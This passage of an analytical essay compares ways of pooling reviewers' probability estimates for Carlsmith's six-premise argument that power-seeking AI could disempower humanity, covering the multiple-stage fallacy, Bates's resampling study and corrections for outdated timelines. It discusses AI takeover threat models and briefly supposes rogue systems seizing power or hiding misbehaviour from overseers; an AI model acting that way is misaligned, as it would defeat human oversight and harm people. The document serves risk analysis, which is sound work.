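To keep the comparison fair, the table below includes only the nine reviewers who gave a usable number for all six premises, which leaves out Soares, Wallace and Anonymous 2. It multiplies each reviewer's own premise estimates to get their final answer, so Kokotajlo counts as 43.5% here instead of 65%. Both columns use the same 54 numbers and differ only in the order of pooling and multiplying.

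| Rule | Multiply each reviewer's premises, then pool | Pool each premise, then multiply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic pool | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median pool | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| Geometric-odds pool | 1.3% | 4.6% |

Pooling the premises first halves the arithmetic result and more than doubles the other two. It also brings the three results much closer together. The highest is about eight times the lowest in the left-hand column and about twice the lowest in the right-hand column.

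Two of the three premises-first results are close to Carlsmith's 5%, but the pooled premises are not especially close to his, so the similar results support his estimate less than they may appear to.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Arithmetic | Median | Geometric-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 61.9% | 65% | 63.8% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 67.2% | 80% | 70.4% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 52.2% | 65% | 39.1% |
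| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 57.6% | 63% | 59.6% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 53.3% | 50% | 48.8% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 83.8% | 90% | 90.4% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **5.6%** | **9.6%** | **4.6%** |

On average, the nine reviewers were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment difficulty and disempowerment and more optimistic about the other four premises, and these differences nearly cancel. The agreement with Carlsmith also depends on Thorstad's estimates. Without them, pooling the premises first gives 7.8%, 10.9% and 10.1%, so the agreement looks mostly like a coincidence.

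### Why the arithmetic pool halves

Multiplying the six premise averages gives 5.6%. This is exactly the average result of every possible chain that combines one of the nine answers on timelines with one of the nine on incentives, and so on through all six premises. There are 9⁶, or 531,441, such chains, and only nine of them use the same reviewer's answers throughout. Averaging premise by premise therefore treats reviewers' answers on one premise as unrelated to their answers on the others.

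Among the real reviewers, Kokotajlo gave a higher probability than Garfinkel on every premise, and Lifland gave a higher one than Aschenbrenner on every premise. Six high probabilities have a far larger product than a mix of high and low ones, and recombining the reviewers' estimates breaks up most of the consistently high sets. The drop from 11.2% to 5.6% measures how consistently optimistic or pessimistic the reviewers are across the premises.

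The next table shows where the gap opens up.

| Premises included | Average of the reviewers' products | Product of the premise averages | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61.9% | 61.9% | 1.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 39.7% | 41.6% | 0.95 |
| 1 to 3 | 24.4% | 21.7% | 1.12 |
| 1 to 4 | 16.2% | 12.5% | 1.29 |
| 1 to 5 | 11.9% | 6.7% | 1.79 |
| 1 to 6 | 11.2% | 5.6% | 2.00 |

Reviewers who thought APS systems likely by 2070 were, if anything, slightly less convinced of the incentives to build them. The gap comes from the later premises, and the disempowerment premise contributes the most.

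Anyone who treats the reviewers as rival models has a good reason to multiply each reviewer's estimates together before pooling. Kokotajlo's answers gave a 47% chance that the first four premises would all come true, and Thorstad's gave 0.0045%. If all four did come true, Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance that disempowerment follows would deserve much more trust than Thorstad's.

Averaging the final answers builds in this change of trust. It is equivalent to averaging the answers on disempowerment with 59% of the weight on Kokotajlo and Lifland combined and 0.003% on Thorstad, which gives 73.7%. Averaging that premise on its own gives Thorstad a ninth of the weight, and the result is 53.3%. This is another case where the result of plain averaging depends on whether people pool or update first. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists this dependence among the arguments against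 plain averaging. Five of Carlsmith's six questions are conditional, so the problem comes up five times in his chain.

### Why the other two results rise

Pooling before or after multiplying gives the same result when we use the geometric mean of the probabilities. The geometric mean of the nine products is 1.2%, and multiplying the six premise means together also gives 1.2%, because multiplying and taking roots can be done in either order.

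Pooling odds adds a further step. If G(p) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a premise is true, and G(1 − p) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that it is false, then

geometric-odds pool = G(p) / (G(p) + G(1 − p))

For alignment difficulty, G(p) is 26.4% and G(1 − p) is 41.1%. They add up to 67.5%, so rescaling them to 100% raises the premise's probability from 26.4% to 39.1%. The two means never add up to more than 100%, so rescaling can never lower a probability, and it raises one most when people disagree strongly. Across the six premises, the increases multiply to a factor of 3.9. Pooling the final answers instead requires only one rescaling, by a factor of 1.13.

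More than half of that 3.9 comes from alignment difficulty and disempowerment, where Thorstad's answers are far below everyone else's. Splitting the question into more premises, with people just as divided on each, would raise the result further. The 4.6% is therefore hard to interpret, because it depends on how many premises Carlsmith happened to use.

The median rises for a different reason. Tarsney has the middle product, 3.5%, but he is below the median on four premises and level with it on two. The reviewers with lower products include Anonymous 1, who is above the median on timelines, alignment difficulty and disempowerment but gave high-impact failures only 10%. One low answer is enough to make a reviewer's whole product low. Taking the median of each premise separately discards these low answers, and the resulting product, 9.6%, is higher than six of the nine reviewers' own products.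 Using medians for the superforecasters produced an error in the opposite direction, so there is no standard correction.

### The resampling study

In 2022, Bates applied recombined chains to AI risk, using a method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). That paper examines why people see no sign of other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. The Drake equation, the usual way to estimate the number of detectable civilisations, multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of stars with planets. Published results ranged from 0.0003 civilisations to 100 million.

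Sandberg and colleagues picked a value for each factor at random from the published estimates, multiplied the seven values, and repeated the process many times. The mean of the results was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100. However, 30% of the results were below one, so an empty galaxy shouldn't be very surprising. They argued that the Fermi paradox came from treating uncertain factors as if they were known.

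Bates thought that the same mistake had inflated estimates of AI risk, and surveyed 42 readers of three online communities interested in the subject. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates modified Carlsmith's chain for the survey by assuming that someone would invent artificial general intelligence, setting no deadline for catastrophe, and adding a premise that nobody would deliberately give the AI a catastrophic task. Bates then generated 5,000 synthetic chains by taking the estimate for each premise from a randomly chosen respondent.

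About half of the chains gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Averaging their log odds gave the headline figure of 1.6%, while the plain average was about 9.6%. In reply to comments, Bates also calculated results for the respondents' intact chains.

| Treatment of the 42 responses | Arithmetic pool | Geometric-odds pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact chains, then pool | 17.3% | 2.3% |
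| Recombined chains, then pool | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Pool each premise, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |

The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% appears only with log odds, and it comes from averaging them after multiplying instead of before. Bates presented it as the effect of taking uncertainty into account, but the plain averages in the lower two rows are almost identical, as the algebra requires. (Missing answers and random sampling explain the small difference.) The same effect appears in the estimates from Carlsmith's nine reviewers, where the geometric-odds pool is 4.6% if the premises are pooled first and about 1.3% for recombined chains.

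The comparison with aliens is also flawed because the Drake equation gives an expected number of civilisations, whereas Carlsmith's chain gives a probability. The expected number can be large even when there is a good chance that there are no civilisations. One commenter pointed out that if a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the risk is 18%, and there is no paradox to dissolve.

The same commenter argued that the headline figure of 1.6% must be too low if the simulation describes worlds we might be living in. In 7.6% of the simulated worlds, the risk was above 35%, so those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7 percentage points, to the overall risk.

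The choice of average mattered for the contest Bates had entered. The FTX Future Fund, which launched it, had put the risk at 15% and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its priorities. An answer of 1.6% would qualify, but 9.6% would not. Bates replied that the preference for log odds was weak and that the distribution was the main result. Another critic accepted averaging log odds but objected to recombining the respondents' estimates, and would have pooled each respondent's total instead.

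The headline result was also sensitive to extreme answers. At a commenter's suggestion, Bates left out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each premise, and the log-odds result rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Open Philanthropy later gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its AI Worldviews Contest.

Bates checked the method on Carlsmith's figures and those of the ten reviewers then available, and again found low-risk chains much more common than high-risk ones. In a version that multiplied the reviewers' odds by 1.5 and treated the invention of AI as certain, between 35% and 40% of the chains gave a risk below 3%. Bates admitted that the factor of 1.5 had no theoretical basis and served only to match the Future Fund's estimate.

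Recombining also gives Thorstad, a very sceptical reviewer, more influence over the distribution. He is one of nine reviewers, so he supplies 11% of the intact chains, but 21% of the recombined chains contain his 0.1% for alignment difficulty, his 0.5% for disempowerment, or both. All of those chains have products below 0.5%. One reader of the essay similarly complained that a few optimistic outliers were "punching above their weight".

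### Aida and Bjorn

Bates thought the strongest objection came from a commenter who imagined two people, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives each of the six premises a probability of 10%, so her probability of catastrophe is one in a million. Bjorn gives each 99%, so his is about 94%.

| Rule | Multiply, then pool | Pool each premise, then multiply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic pool | 47% | 2.6% |
| Geometric-odds pool | 0.4% | 20.6% |

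With two people and six premises there are 64 possible chains, and only one uses Bjorn's answer for every premise. Replacing just one of his answers with Aida's cuts the product from 94% to 9.5%, and a chain with three answers from each person comes to 0.1%. The average of all 64 products is 2.6%.

The commenter argued that pooling each premise separately treats Aida and Bjorn as if each were right about some steps and wrong about others. It seems much more likely that they have different pictures of the world and that one picture is broadly right. If the first premise came true, Bjorn's share of the weight should rise from 50% to 91%, and the second premise should then get a probability of about 91% as well. Pooling each premise separately gives the second premise 54.5%, the same as the first, because it ignores what the first premise coming true would show about whom to trust.

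Bates replied that the survey answers were only modestly correlated, mostly among the questions about alignment. That correlation still seems large enough to matter, since the plain average of the intact chains is 1.8 times that of the recombined chains, close to the factor of 2.0 for Carlsmith's reviewers. Bates also preferred 0.4% to 47% for Aida and Bjorn, because a plain average treats one in a million much like 1%. That is a reason to average log odds at the end, but not to recombine the chains. The commenter later accepted that the example was more a case against assuming independence than a case for the plain average.

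### When to mix premises

Reasonable arguments support pooling premises first. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, develop a general theory of this approach, in which the group settles the probabilities of basic claims and derives the rest from them. This resembles how a careful person reasons from premises to a conclusion. It also guards against what Dietrich and List call a "spurious" consensus, in which people agree on a conclusion but not on its basis. For example, Wallace and Anonymous 1 reached the same 2% by different routes.

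However, Dietrich and List have in mind basic claims such as "it will rain" and "it will be hot". To get the probability of both, the group also needs an estimate of how strongly rain and heat are correlated. Dietrich and List's first reason for pooling the premises separately is that a person's belief about a premise may influence other beliefs without being influenced by them. Carlsmith's later premises don't fit that description, because a person's estimate for each one depends on how they imagine the earlier steps coming true.

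Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much this can matter in a different chain, where humanity survives if any of four safeguards works: technical limits on AI, a ban on research, alignment, or human oversight. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of disaster is 6.25%. But some methods of oversight would rely on aligned AI, so they are unavailable once alignment has failed. If half of the methods rely on aligned AI, oversight has only a 25% chance of working, and the risk rises to 9.4%. If a third rely on aligned AI and another third on a ban, it rises to 10.4%. Two people who agree about how well each method works could therefore give different answers about oversight because one has thought harder about what the earlier failures rule out.

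Anonymous 1's numbers may have a similar explanation. This reviewer gave high-impact failures 10%, expecting early warnings to prevent them, and gave disempowerment 90%. A natural reading is that failures on that scale would happen only if the warnings had gone badly wrong, in which case people would probably be unable to recover. Lifland gave the same two premises 90% and 80%. Multiplying Lifland's 90% for failures by Anonymous 1's 90% for disempowerment gives 81%, which is higher than the 72% from Lifland's own two answers or the 9% from Anonymous 1's. This applies an estimate meant for a world where the warnings have failed to one where failures were always likely.

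Reviewers also drew the boundaries between premises differently. Aschenbrenner mostly left milder takeovers out of his 20% for disempowerment, so multiplying it by another reviewer's probability for the catastrophe premise may discount those takeovers twice.

A person's answers to other questions can also show how far to trust their answer to this one. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives an example in which someone asks two unfamiliar professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and how likely he is to be an extraterrestrial. If a professor gives a silly answer about extraterrestrials, their answer about where Nixon lives should probably get no weight. On Carlsmith's panel, Anonymous 2's strange answer to the catastrophe premise is a reason to wonder how that reviewer read the other questions. Anyone who pools one premise at a time will miss this evidence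 unless they first look at each reviewer's answers together.

It is therefore reasonable to combine one reviewer's estimate for an early premise with another's estimate for a later one if both mean the same thing by each premise and the second reviewer's estimate would stay the same in the world the first imagines. The timelines premise comes closest to meeting this test because it is the only one that doesn't depend on earlier premises, and a reviewer can know a lot about the pace of AI progress without knowing much about whether governments would contain a dangerous system. But even timelines can affect the later estimates. Kokotajlo's median date for such AI was 2030, and he may have been imagining a world with much less time to prepare than Aschenbrenner was.

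A reasonable compromise is to pool timelines separately and keep each reviewer's other five answers together. For the nine reviewers, this gives 9.9% with plain averages, 4.2% with medians and 1.6% with log odds. All three are much closer to the results from keeping each reviewer's answers intact than to those from pooling every premise separately. Most of the effect of pooling premises first therefore comes from mixing different reviewers' answers to the other five premises, which is the hardest step to justify.

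### Reporting the distribution instead

Bates thought that arguments about averages missed the point. The average person has slightly fewer than two legs, but almost everyone has exactly two. Similarly, a middling average risk may describe neither a world where AI is nearly safe nor one where it is extremely dangerous. Bates wanted funders to spend more on finding out which kind of world this is, and suggested starting with whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

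Another example from Bates shows when a distribution is useful. Suppose houses in a neighbourhood have about a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then reveals that houses wired by an electrician named Smith have a 50% chance and the others have a 1% chance. The average risk to a new owner is the same as before, but it is now well worth finding out who wired the house before buying expensive insurance.

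A survey of single probabilities can't provide that information by itself. As a commenter on the essay observed, one respondent may say 50% because they think survival depends on something like a coin toss. Another may say 50% because they think alignment is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Their answers are identical, but more research could help the second respondent a great deal and the first not at all. The spread of answers shows how much people disagree, not how the risk varies between possible worlds.

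Other methods keep the disagreement as a range. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) describes some that turn individual answers of 20% and 40% into a group answer of "between 20% and 40%". For Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, the range would be too wide to guide most decisions.

The reviewers' final answers are more informative than either that range or a set of recombined chains. Six of the twelve are below 3%, two are between 3% and 10%, and four are above 10%. Publishing these answers alongside any pooled figure lets readers see the split without relying on chains that no reviewer gave. A funder deciding how much to spend still has to weigh the low estimates against the high ones.

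## Correcting the answers before pooling them

Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, but no pooling rule can remove an error that everyone shares, because every rule takes the answers as given. If something about the survey had led all twelve reviewers to report half of what they would otherwise have said, the arithmetic and median pools would be half as large as they should be, and the geometric-odds pool somewhat less than half.

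There are two reasons to suspect such an error here. First, Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland all thought that multiplying many steps together makes catastrophe look less likely than it is. Second, the answers date from 2021 to 2023, and the first premise, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, looks much more likely now than it did to most of the reviewers.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares later led, named the first problem. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six steps Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each step, and so about a 2% chance of the nomination. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four of the six. On Silver's figures, his chance of getting through the other two was 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%. That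 implies probabilities of something like 90% and 80% for the last two steps, which would have sounded very overconfident in 2015.

Yudkowsky blamed three habits. People judge a later step without properly imagining that the earlier ones have happened, they overlook other routes to the same result, and they prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale. With enough steps, the last habit can make almost anything look improbable. He thought this habit was especially dangerous for people who have read a lot about overconfidence, as many of Carlsmith's reviewers probably have.

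A single forecast, chosen after it failed, is weak evidence of a general bias. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's chain of estimates about cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps and that he knew of no other route nearly as likely. He wanted more examples of how such estimates turn out before anyone called the method a fallacy.

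But a commenter showed why even a careful person might not condition enough. Kaufman's figures implied that a person's preservation had only about a 3% chance of going well. If it did go well, one explanation for this surprising result would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman would have had to make this kind of adjustment for around 30 steps.

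People accept multiplying the six probabilities together, but disagree about whether anyone can estimate them accurately and how much of the risk comes from scenarios the six premises don't cover.

### Which side needs everything to go right

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares pointed out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two, and Soares worried that the format had produced it.

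This coincidence is less informative than it looks. If the format had determined Carlsmith's answers, his total probability should have been much lower with six premises than with three, but the two totals nearly match. The geometric mean of his probabilities was 61% with six premises and 36% with three, so he did lower his probabilities when he merged the steps. He was trying to be consistent, though, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be if he had made the two estimates independently.

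Soares's better argument is that if the early steps came true, the remaining ones should become much more likely. The future usually surprises people, so if it follows the first few steps of a story written in advance, some underlying cause is probably at work. When he estimated the six premises himself, he gave them 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. His three-premise answer was 77%, and he took the gap as a sign that he too had failed to condition enough.

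Soares thought that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage (the fourth premise) but unable to kill everyone, so a system that had done the damage could probably kill everyone too. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been thinking about revising his figure for disempowerment (the fifth premise) to reflect this link. Raising it from 40% to 70% would take his total from 5.1% to 9.0%.

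But telling people to condition properly doesn't settle which way their answers should move. Learning that a disaster had happened could also make the next step *less* likely, because the disaster would alarm people. Carlsmith imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before it is contained. He expected this to lead to research bans and to countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares expected the world to waste any smaller warning, as he thought it had wasted COVID-19. He called the pandemic a $10 trillion warning that had not even stopped risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but noted that much smaller nuclear accidents had provoked strong reactions. The superforecasters evidently leaned towards the more hopeful view, since their final median for disempowerment was only 5%.

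Soares also objected that the chain makes catastrophe the outcome that needs many things to go right. Carlsmith had tried to offset framing effects by rewriting his premises positively, as reasons why things might turn out well. In that version, though, humanity is safe if *any* of the premises fails. Someone who gives each of six escape routes a 50% chance will conclude that humanity has a 98% chance of surviving. Soares wanted to see a version in which survival is the conjunction:

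| What humanity might need in order to survive to 2070 | Illustrative probability |
| --- | --- |
| At least 20 years to prepare | 50% |
| A fairly easy technical problem | 75% |
| A research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently | 60% |
| **All three** | **22.5%** |

These weren't his real estimates. He wanted to show that the same modest-sounding uncertainty can produce a 5% risk or a 77.5% risk, depending on which side has to satisfy all the conditions.

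Carlsmith answered that the second figure depends on a hidden premise that humanity needs all three conditions to survive. If humanity still had an 80% chance of surviving with at least one missing, its overall chance of survival would be 84.5%, and the risk 15.5%. Soares's table is useful mainly because it leads people to consider what happens when those conditions fail, a question that is not an explicit part of Carlsmith's chain.

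In his version of the objection, Lifland compares the problem to a strategy board game. Good players look for "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. For AI, that might mean a world in which the major developers have slowed down and safe systems help to stop anyone from building dangerous ones. Carlsmith's questions are instead about avoiding a disaster, and Lifland thought this leads people to picture one dangerous system, or a small group of them, and ask whether it would succeed. He thought they should ask whether the world will reach a point where nobody deploys such a system.

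The chance of a takeover can depend heavily on the number of developers. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that takes over, the chance that at least one will is 64%. Someone thinking about a typical developer would find 64% absurdly high. Real developers' chances aren't independent, since they use similar methods and watch each other's mistakes, but the example shows why Lifland thought very high answers might be right even though they feel overconfident.

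Carlsmith agreed that the report could say more about the need for such a state, but he thought asking about good outcomes in general was too broad, because it would bring in human misuse of AI, unrelated disasters and merely mediocre futures. Lifland accepted that the wider question would be harder, but replied that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent them.

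### Reasons to keep the chain

Carlsmith's main defence is that some arguments do have many parts. His example is a prediction that on the next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. A warning against too many steps shouldn't make that prediction seem more likely. He thought the skill was to divide an argument where it naturally divides and to make any common cause a separate premise. In Silver's case, this would have meant asking whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner.

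He found it harder to name a common cause for the AI premises. His candidates included very rapid progress in AI, generally incompetent responses by societies, and Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he saw no reason the difficulty of alignment should depend much on when APS systems arrive or how well governments react.

He also doubted that much risk lay outside the chain. Almost any scenario in which power-seeking AI takes over includes capable systems, great damage and the disempowerment of humanity, so the last three premises exclude very few scenarios. The most likely gaps were cases where developers build dangerous systems without strong incentives, or where alignment is easy and people fail at it anyway. He did not think these cases made up close to half of the risk. If they did, the total would be about 10%.

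Psychologists have long known of a bias in the opposite direction, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than one of its own parts because the details make it easier to picture. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft, who had used chains of up to four steps in geopolitical forecasting, thought they helped for a related reason. In the commenter's view, people overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and an early warning sign, such as a border clash, makes them predict war too readily. Asking about each step in between usually lowers the estimate. Someone in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post recalled that the best forecasters in an earlier tournament used the method all the time.

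The pseudonymous forum writer TFD, in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, suggests that arguments with many possible routes to disaster have a similar problem, because people who overestimate the probability of each route will overestimate the total. Six independent routes with a 20% chance each would give a 74% chance of disaster, but if the true chance of each were 5%, the total would be 26%. TFD adds that people rarely do the calculation and instead just call the case for something "disjunctive", which leaves the listener with an exaggerated impression.

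People also differ about which outcome needs a special explanation. Another commenter on the draft thought a 5% risk was surprisingly confident that all would be well, because the world already looked like one heading for this kind of disaster. Carlsmith felt the opposite, because the story in his report seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he expected such stories to be wrong in general, often in ways their authors never considered. He had already lowered his numbers somewhat for this reason.

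### Comparing products with direct estimates

The extra question in Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters about this bias. The published table of forecasts leaves out their replies, but readers can use it to compare each person's product with their overall answer.

Thirteen of the 18 superforecasters who gave a numerical overall answer gave one that roughly matches their product. Most of them presumably just multiplied, so their answers aren't evidence about bias. Another person's published figures are averages of two sets of forecasts and can't be checked this way. The remaining four appear below, with Carlsmith and the three reviewers who gave or mentioned a figure reached by another method.

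| Respondent | Product of six premises | Figure reached another way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soares | 69% | 77%, from three premises |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65%, his overall judgement |
| Superforecaster | 16% | 12% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 4.6%, from three premises |
| Superforecaster | 2.8% | 5% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | "a couple percent", what he would have guessed |
| Superforecaster | 0.4% | 15% |
| Superforecaster | 0.007% | 5% |

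Six of the eight estimates are higher without the six-step multiplication, three of them by at least a factor of five. Garfinkel, one of the reviewers least worried about AI takeover, said he was sympathetic to the idea that so many steps had biased his answer downward, even if the argument really does have many steps.

This somewhat supports Soares's side, but it doesn't show which method is more accurate. If people overrate vivid stories, their direct guesses should be too high, and the product should correct them. Soares and Kokotajlo had also decided that the format was biased before they reported a difference. The larger gaps among the superforecasters may come from misunderstanding a question.

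Kokotajlo also had a reason for a higher answer that does not involve the premises, because he thought people should defer at least a little to the pessimists. If the pessimists put the risk at 90% and someone gives them a 10% chance of being right, that alone adds 9 percentage points to the person's estimate. Carlsmith suggested a similar two-step argument to Soares, asking first whether artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2070 and then whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what follows. Both arguments resemble the one for averaging probabilities and have the same weakness, because the answer depends on how likely the pessimists are to be right.

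### How much a correction would matter

A small bias shared by all the premise estimates produces a large bias in the total. Suppose the correct odds of every premise are one and a half times the odds people give. Carlsmith's 40% would become 50%, his 65% would become 74%, and his total would rise from 5.1% to 11.2%. The table shows the same correction for the nine reviewers who answered all six questions, with each person's probabilities multiplied together before pooling.

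| | Arithmetic pool | Median pool | Geometric-odds pool | Carlsmith |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premises as given | 11.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| Odds of every premise raised by half | 17.2% | 8.6% | 3.3% | 11.2% |

The correction more than doubles the median and geometric-odds pools. It raises the arithmetic pool by a smaller factor because that pool depends mostly on Kokotajlo's and Lifland's answers, which were already closer to 100%.

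The factor of one and a half is arbitrary, but it is roughly consistent with what two reviewers said about their own answers. Doubling the odds of each of Kokotajlo's premises raises their product from 44% to 65%, which is his overall judgement. Multiplying the odds of each of Garfinkel's premises by one and a half gives 1.3%, and doubling them gives 2.8%, so a factor between the two would match his "couple percent". If people instead overstate the odds of each premise, and the right odds are two-thirds of what they say, Carlsmith's total falls to 2.0%.

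The correction also assumes that people understate the probability of *every* premise. That fits the complaint that they fail to condition on the earlier steps, but it doesn't follow from the complaint that they avoid extreme probabilities. People who avoid extremes stay too close to 50%, so a correction should raise the answers that are above 50% and lower those that are below. Multiplying the log odds of each of Carlsmith's premises by 1.5 does this. His two answers of 40% fall to 35%, his higher answers rise, and his overall estimate hardly changes, at 5.6%. Avoiding extreme numbers is therefore a serious problem for his estimate only if the right numbers are mostly high, which he and Soares disagree about.

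A modest upward adjustment for insufficient conditioning seems reasonable, since Carlsmith himself noticed a link he had missed and most of the direct estimates are higher. The evidence is too limited to justify a particular adjustment factor.

### If APS systems become feasible

The age of the answers is easier to correct for. Timelines comes first in the chain, so dividing a reviewer's final answer by their timelines probability gives their estimate of the risk if APS systems become feasible by 2070.

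| Reviewer | Timelines | Final answer | Final answer if timelines holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soares | 85% | 77% | 91% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 16% |
| Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
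| Anonymous 2 | 99% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
| **Arithmetic pool** | | **16.8%** | **23.6%** |
| **Median pool** | | **2.75%** | **10.1%** |
| **Geometric-odds pool** | | **1.3%** | **2.8%** |
| **Carlsmith** | **65%** | **5%** | **7.7%** |

The median pool changes most, rising from a little over half of Carlsmith's figure to well above it. Much of this rise is due to Wallace, who moves from the lower half of the panel to fourth place. Without him the median would be 6.4%, below Carlsmith's 7.7%, so the higher median doesn't show that the typical reviewer is now more worried than Carlsmith.

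Treating the premise as certain is probably only a small simplification. APS systems need to beat the best humans only at *some* important tasks, and more than 43 years remain to build them. By 2026 forecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact, and their earlier forecasts of AI progress had proved too low, as *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports.

Some readers may still want to leave room for doubt about timelines. If Carlsmith and every reviewer had put the timelines premise at 90%, the pooled estimates would be 21.2%, 9.1% and 2.3%, and Carlsmith's own estimate would be 6.9%.

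### Whether the other premises stay fixed

Dividing by a reviewer's timelines estimate assumes that their other estimates would stay the same. That is correct if we have learned only that APS systems will be feasible at some point before 2070. But the evidence since 2021 suggests that they will come early in that period and that today's methods may be enough to build them, and either could affect the later premises.

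An early arrival leaves less time to prepare. Carlsmith asked Soares how his numbers would change if artificial general intelligence came after 2070, and Soares said he would give humanity much better odds. An early arrival also leaves more time for a catastrophe before the 2070 deadline. Systems that become feasible in 2030 have 40 years to cause one, while systems that become feasible in 2060 have ten.

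Wallace's estimates may depend more on how APS systems are built than on when. He suspected that people would need to understand an AI system's goals to build an APS system, and he doubted that anyone would instil those goals through a method as crude as training data. His 30% for alignment difficulty seems to rest partly on these views. If developers reach APS systems by scaling up the training methods he considered too crude, he would have reason to raise that figure, and his 20% in the table would be too low.

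Aschenbrenner's reasons for optimism could weaken too. If AI systems become capable of long-range planning earlier than he expected, there may be fewer other capable systems to help contain the dangerous ones.

Other evidence could lower the probabilities of the later premises. Carlsmith thought it better for warning signs to come early, while systems are weak enough to control and researchers have time to respond. Years of experience with fairly capable systems might show that training away power-seeking is as easy as Garfinkel hoped. But visible misbehaviour could also fall because more capable systems had become better at hiding it, as Carlsmith feared.

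A change in timelines alone cannot explain why Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Even complete certainty about timelines would raise his 2021 answer only to 7.7%, or to just under 10% with the extra percentage point or two that he allowed for scenarios outside the chain. He must therefore have become more worried about at least one other premise, or about those outside scenarios.

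Applying both corrections means treating timelines as certain and raising the odds of the other five premises by half. For the nine reviewers with complete chains, the arithmetic pool is then 22.6%, the median 13.2% and the geometric-odds pool 5.4%. Carlsmith's figure becomes 15.2%. The highest pool is about four times the lowest, down from almost nine times before either correction. For most of the pools, however, the choice of rule still changes the answer more than either correction does.

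### What the reviewers have said since

Several reviewers have published later views, though on different questions. Aschenbrenner, who gave APS systems a 25% chance of being feasible by 2070, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". This is a much stronger claim than the premise he had doubted, because it concerns more general systems and an earlier date. Changing his timelines answer to 100% and keeping his other 2021 answers would raise his total only to 2.0%, and he would still be one of the less worried reviewers.

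Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* in 2024 that there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. That is close to his earlier estimate of 65%, but the new one has no 2070 deadline, and "catastrophic harm" could include disasters from which humanity recovers.

In 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its title states a near-certainty, conditional on someone building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, with anything like current methods. The closest figure in Soares's review is the 91% he implied for catastrophe if APS systems become feasible, but APS systems can be less capable than superintelligence. Thorstad's 2026 paper shows that he still has the doubts about power-seeking from his review.

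## How the pooling rules have done on questions with known outcomes

Forecasters have compared the three pooling rules on hundreds of questions that have since resolved. For human forecasts, averaging the log odds has usually done as well as the other two rules or slightly better.

Most of the comparisons use the Brier score, which averages the squared errors, so someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some also use the logarithmic score, with its sign reversed so that a lower score is better on both measures.

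### Tests with human forecasters

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) pooled forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. Its rule averages the log odds and multiplies the result by a constant, which moves the pooled estimate away from 50%. The rule had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and some more complicated rules. According to Sevilla, averaging the log odds without the constant also beat the mean and the median. The rule performed well even though the forecasts did not fit its statistical assumptions, according to a forum summary, *Aggregating forecasts*.

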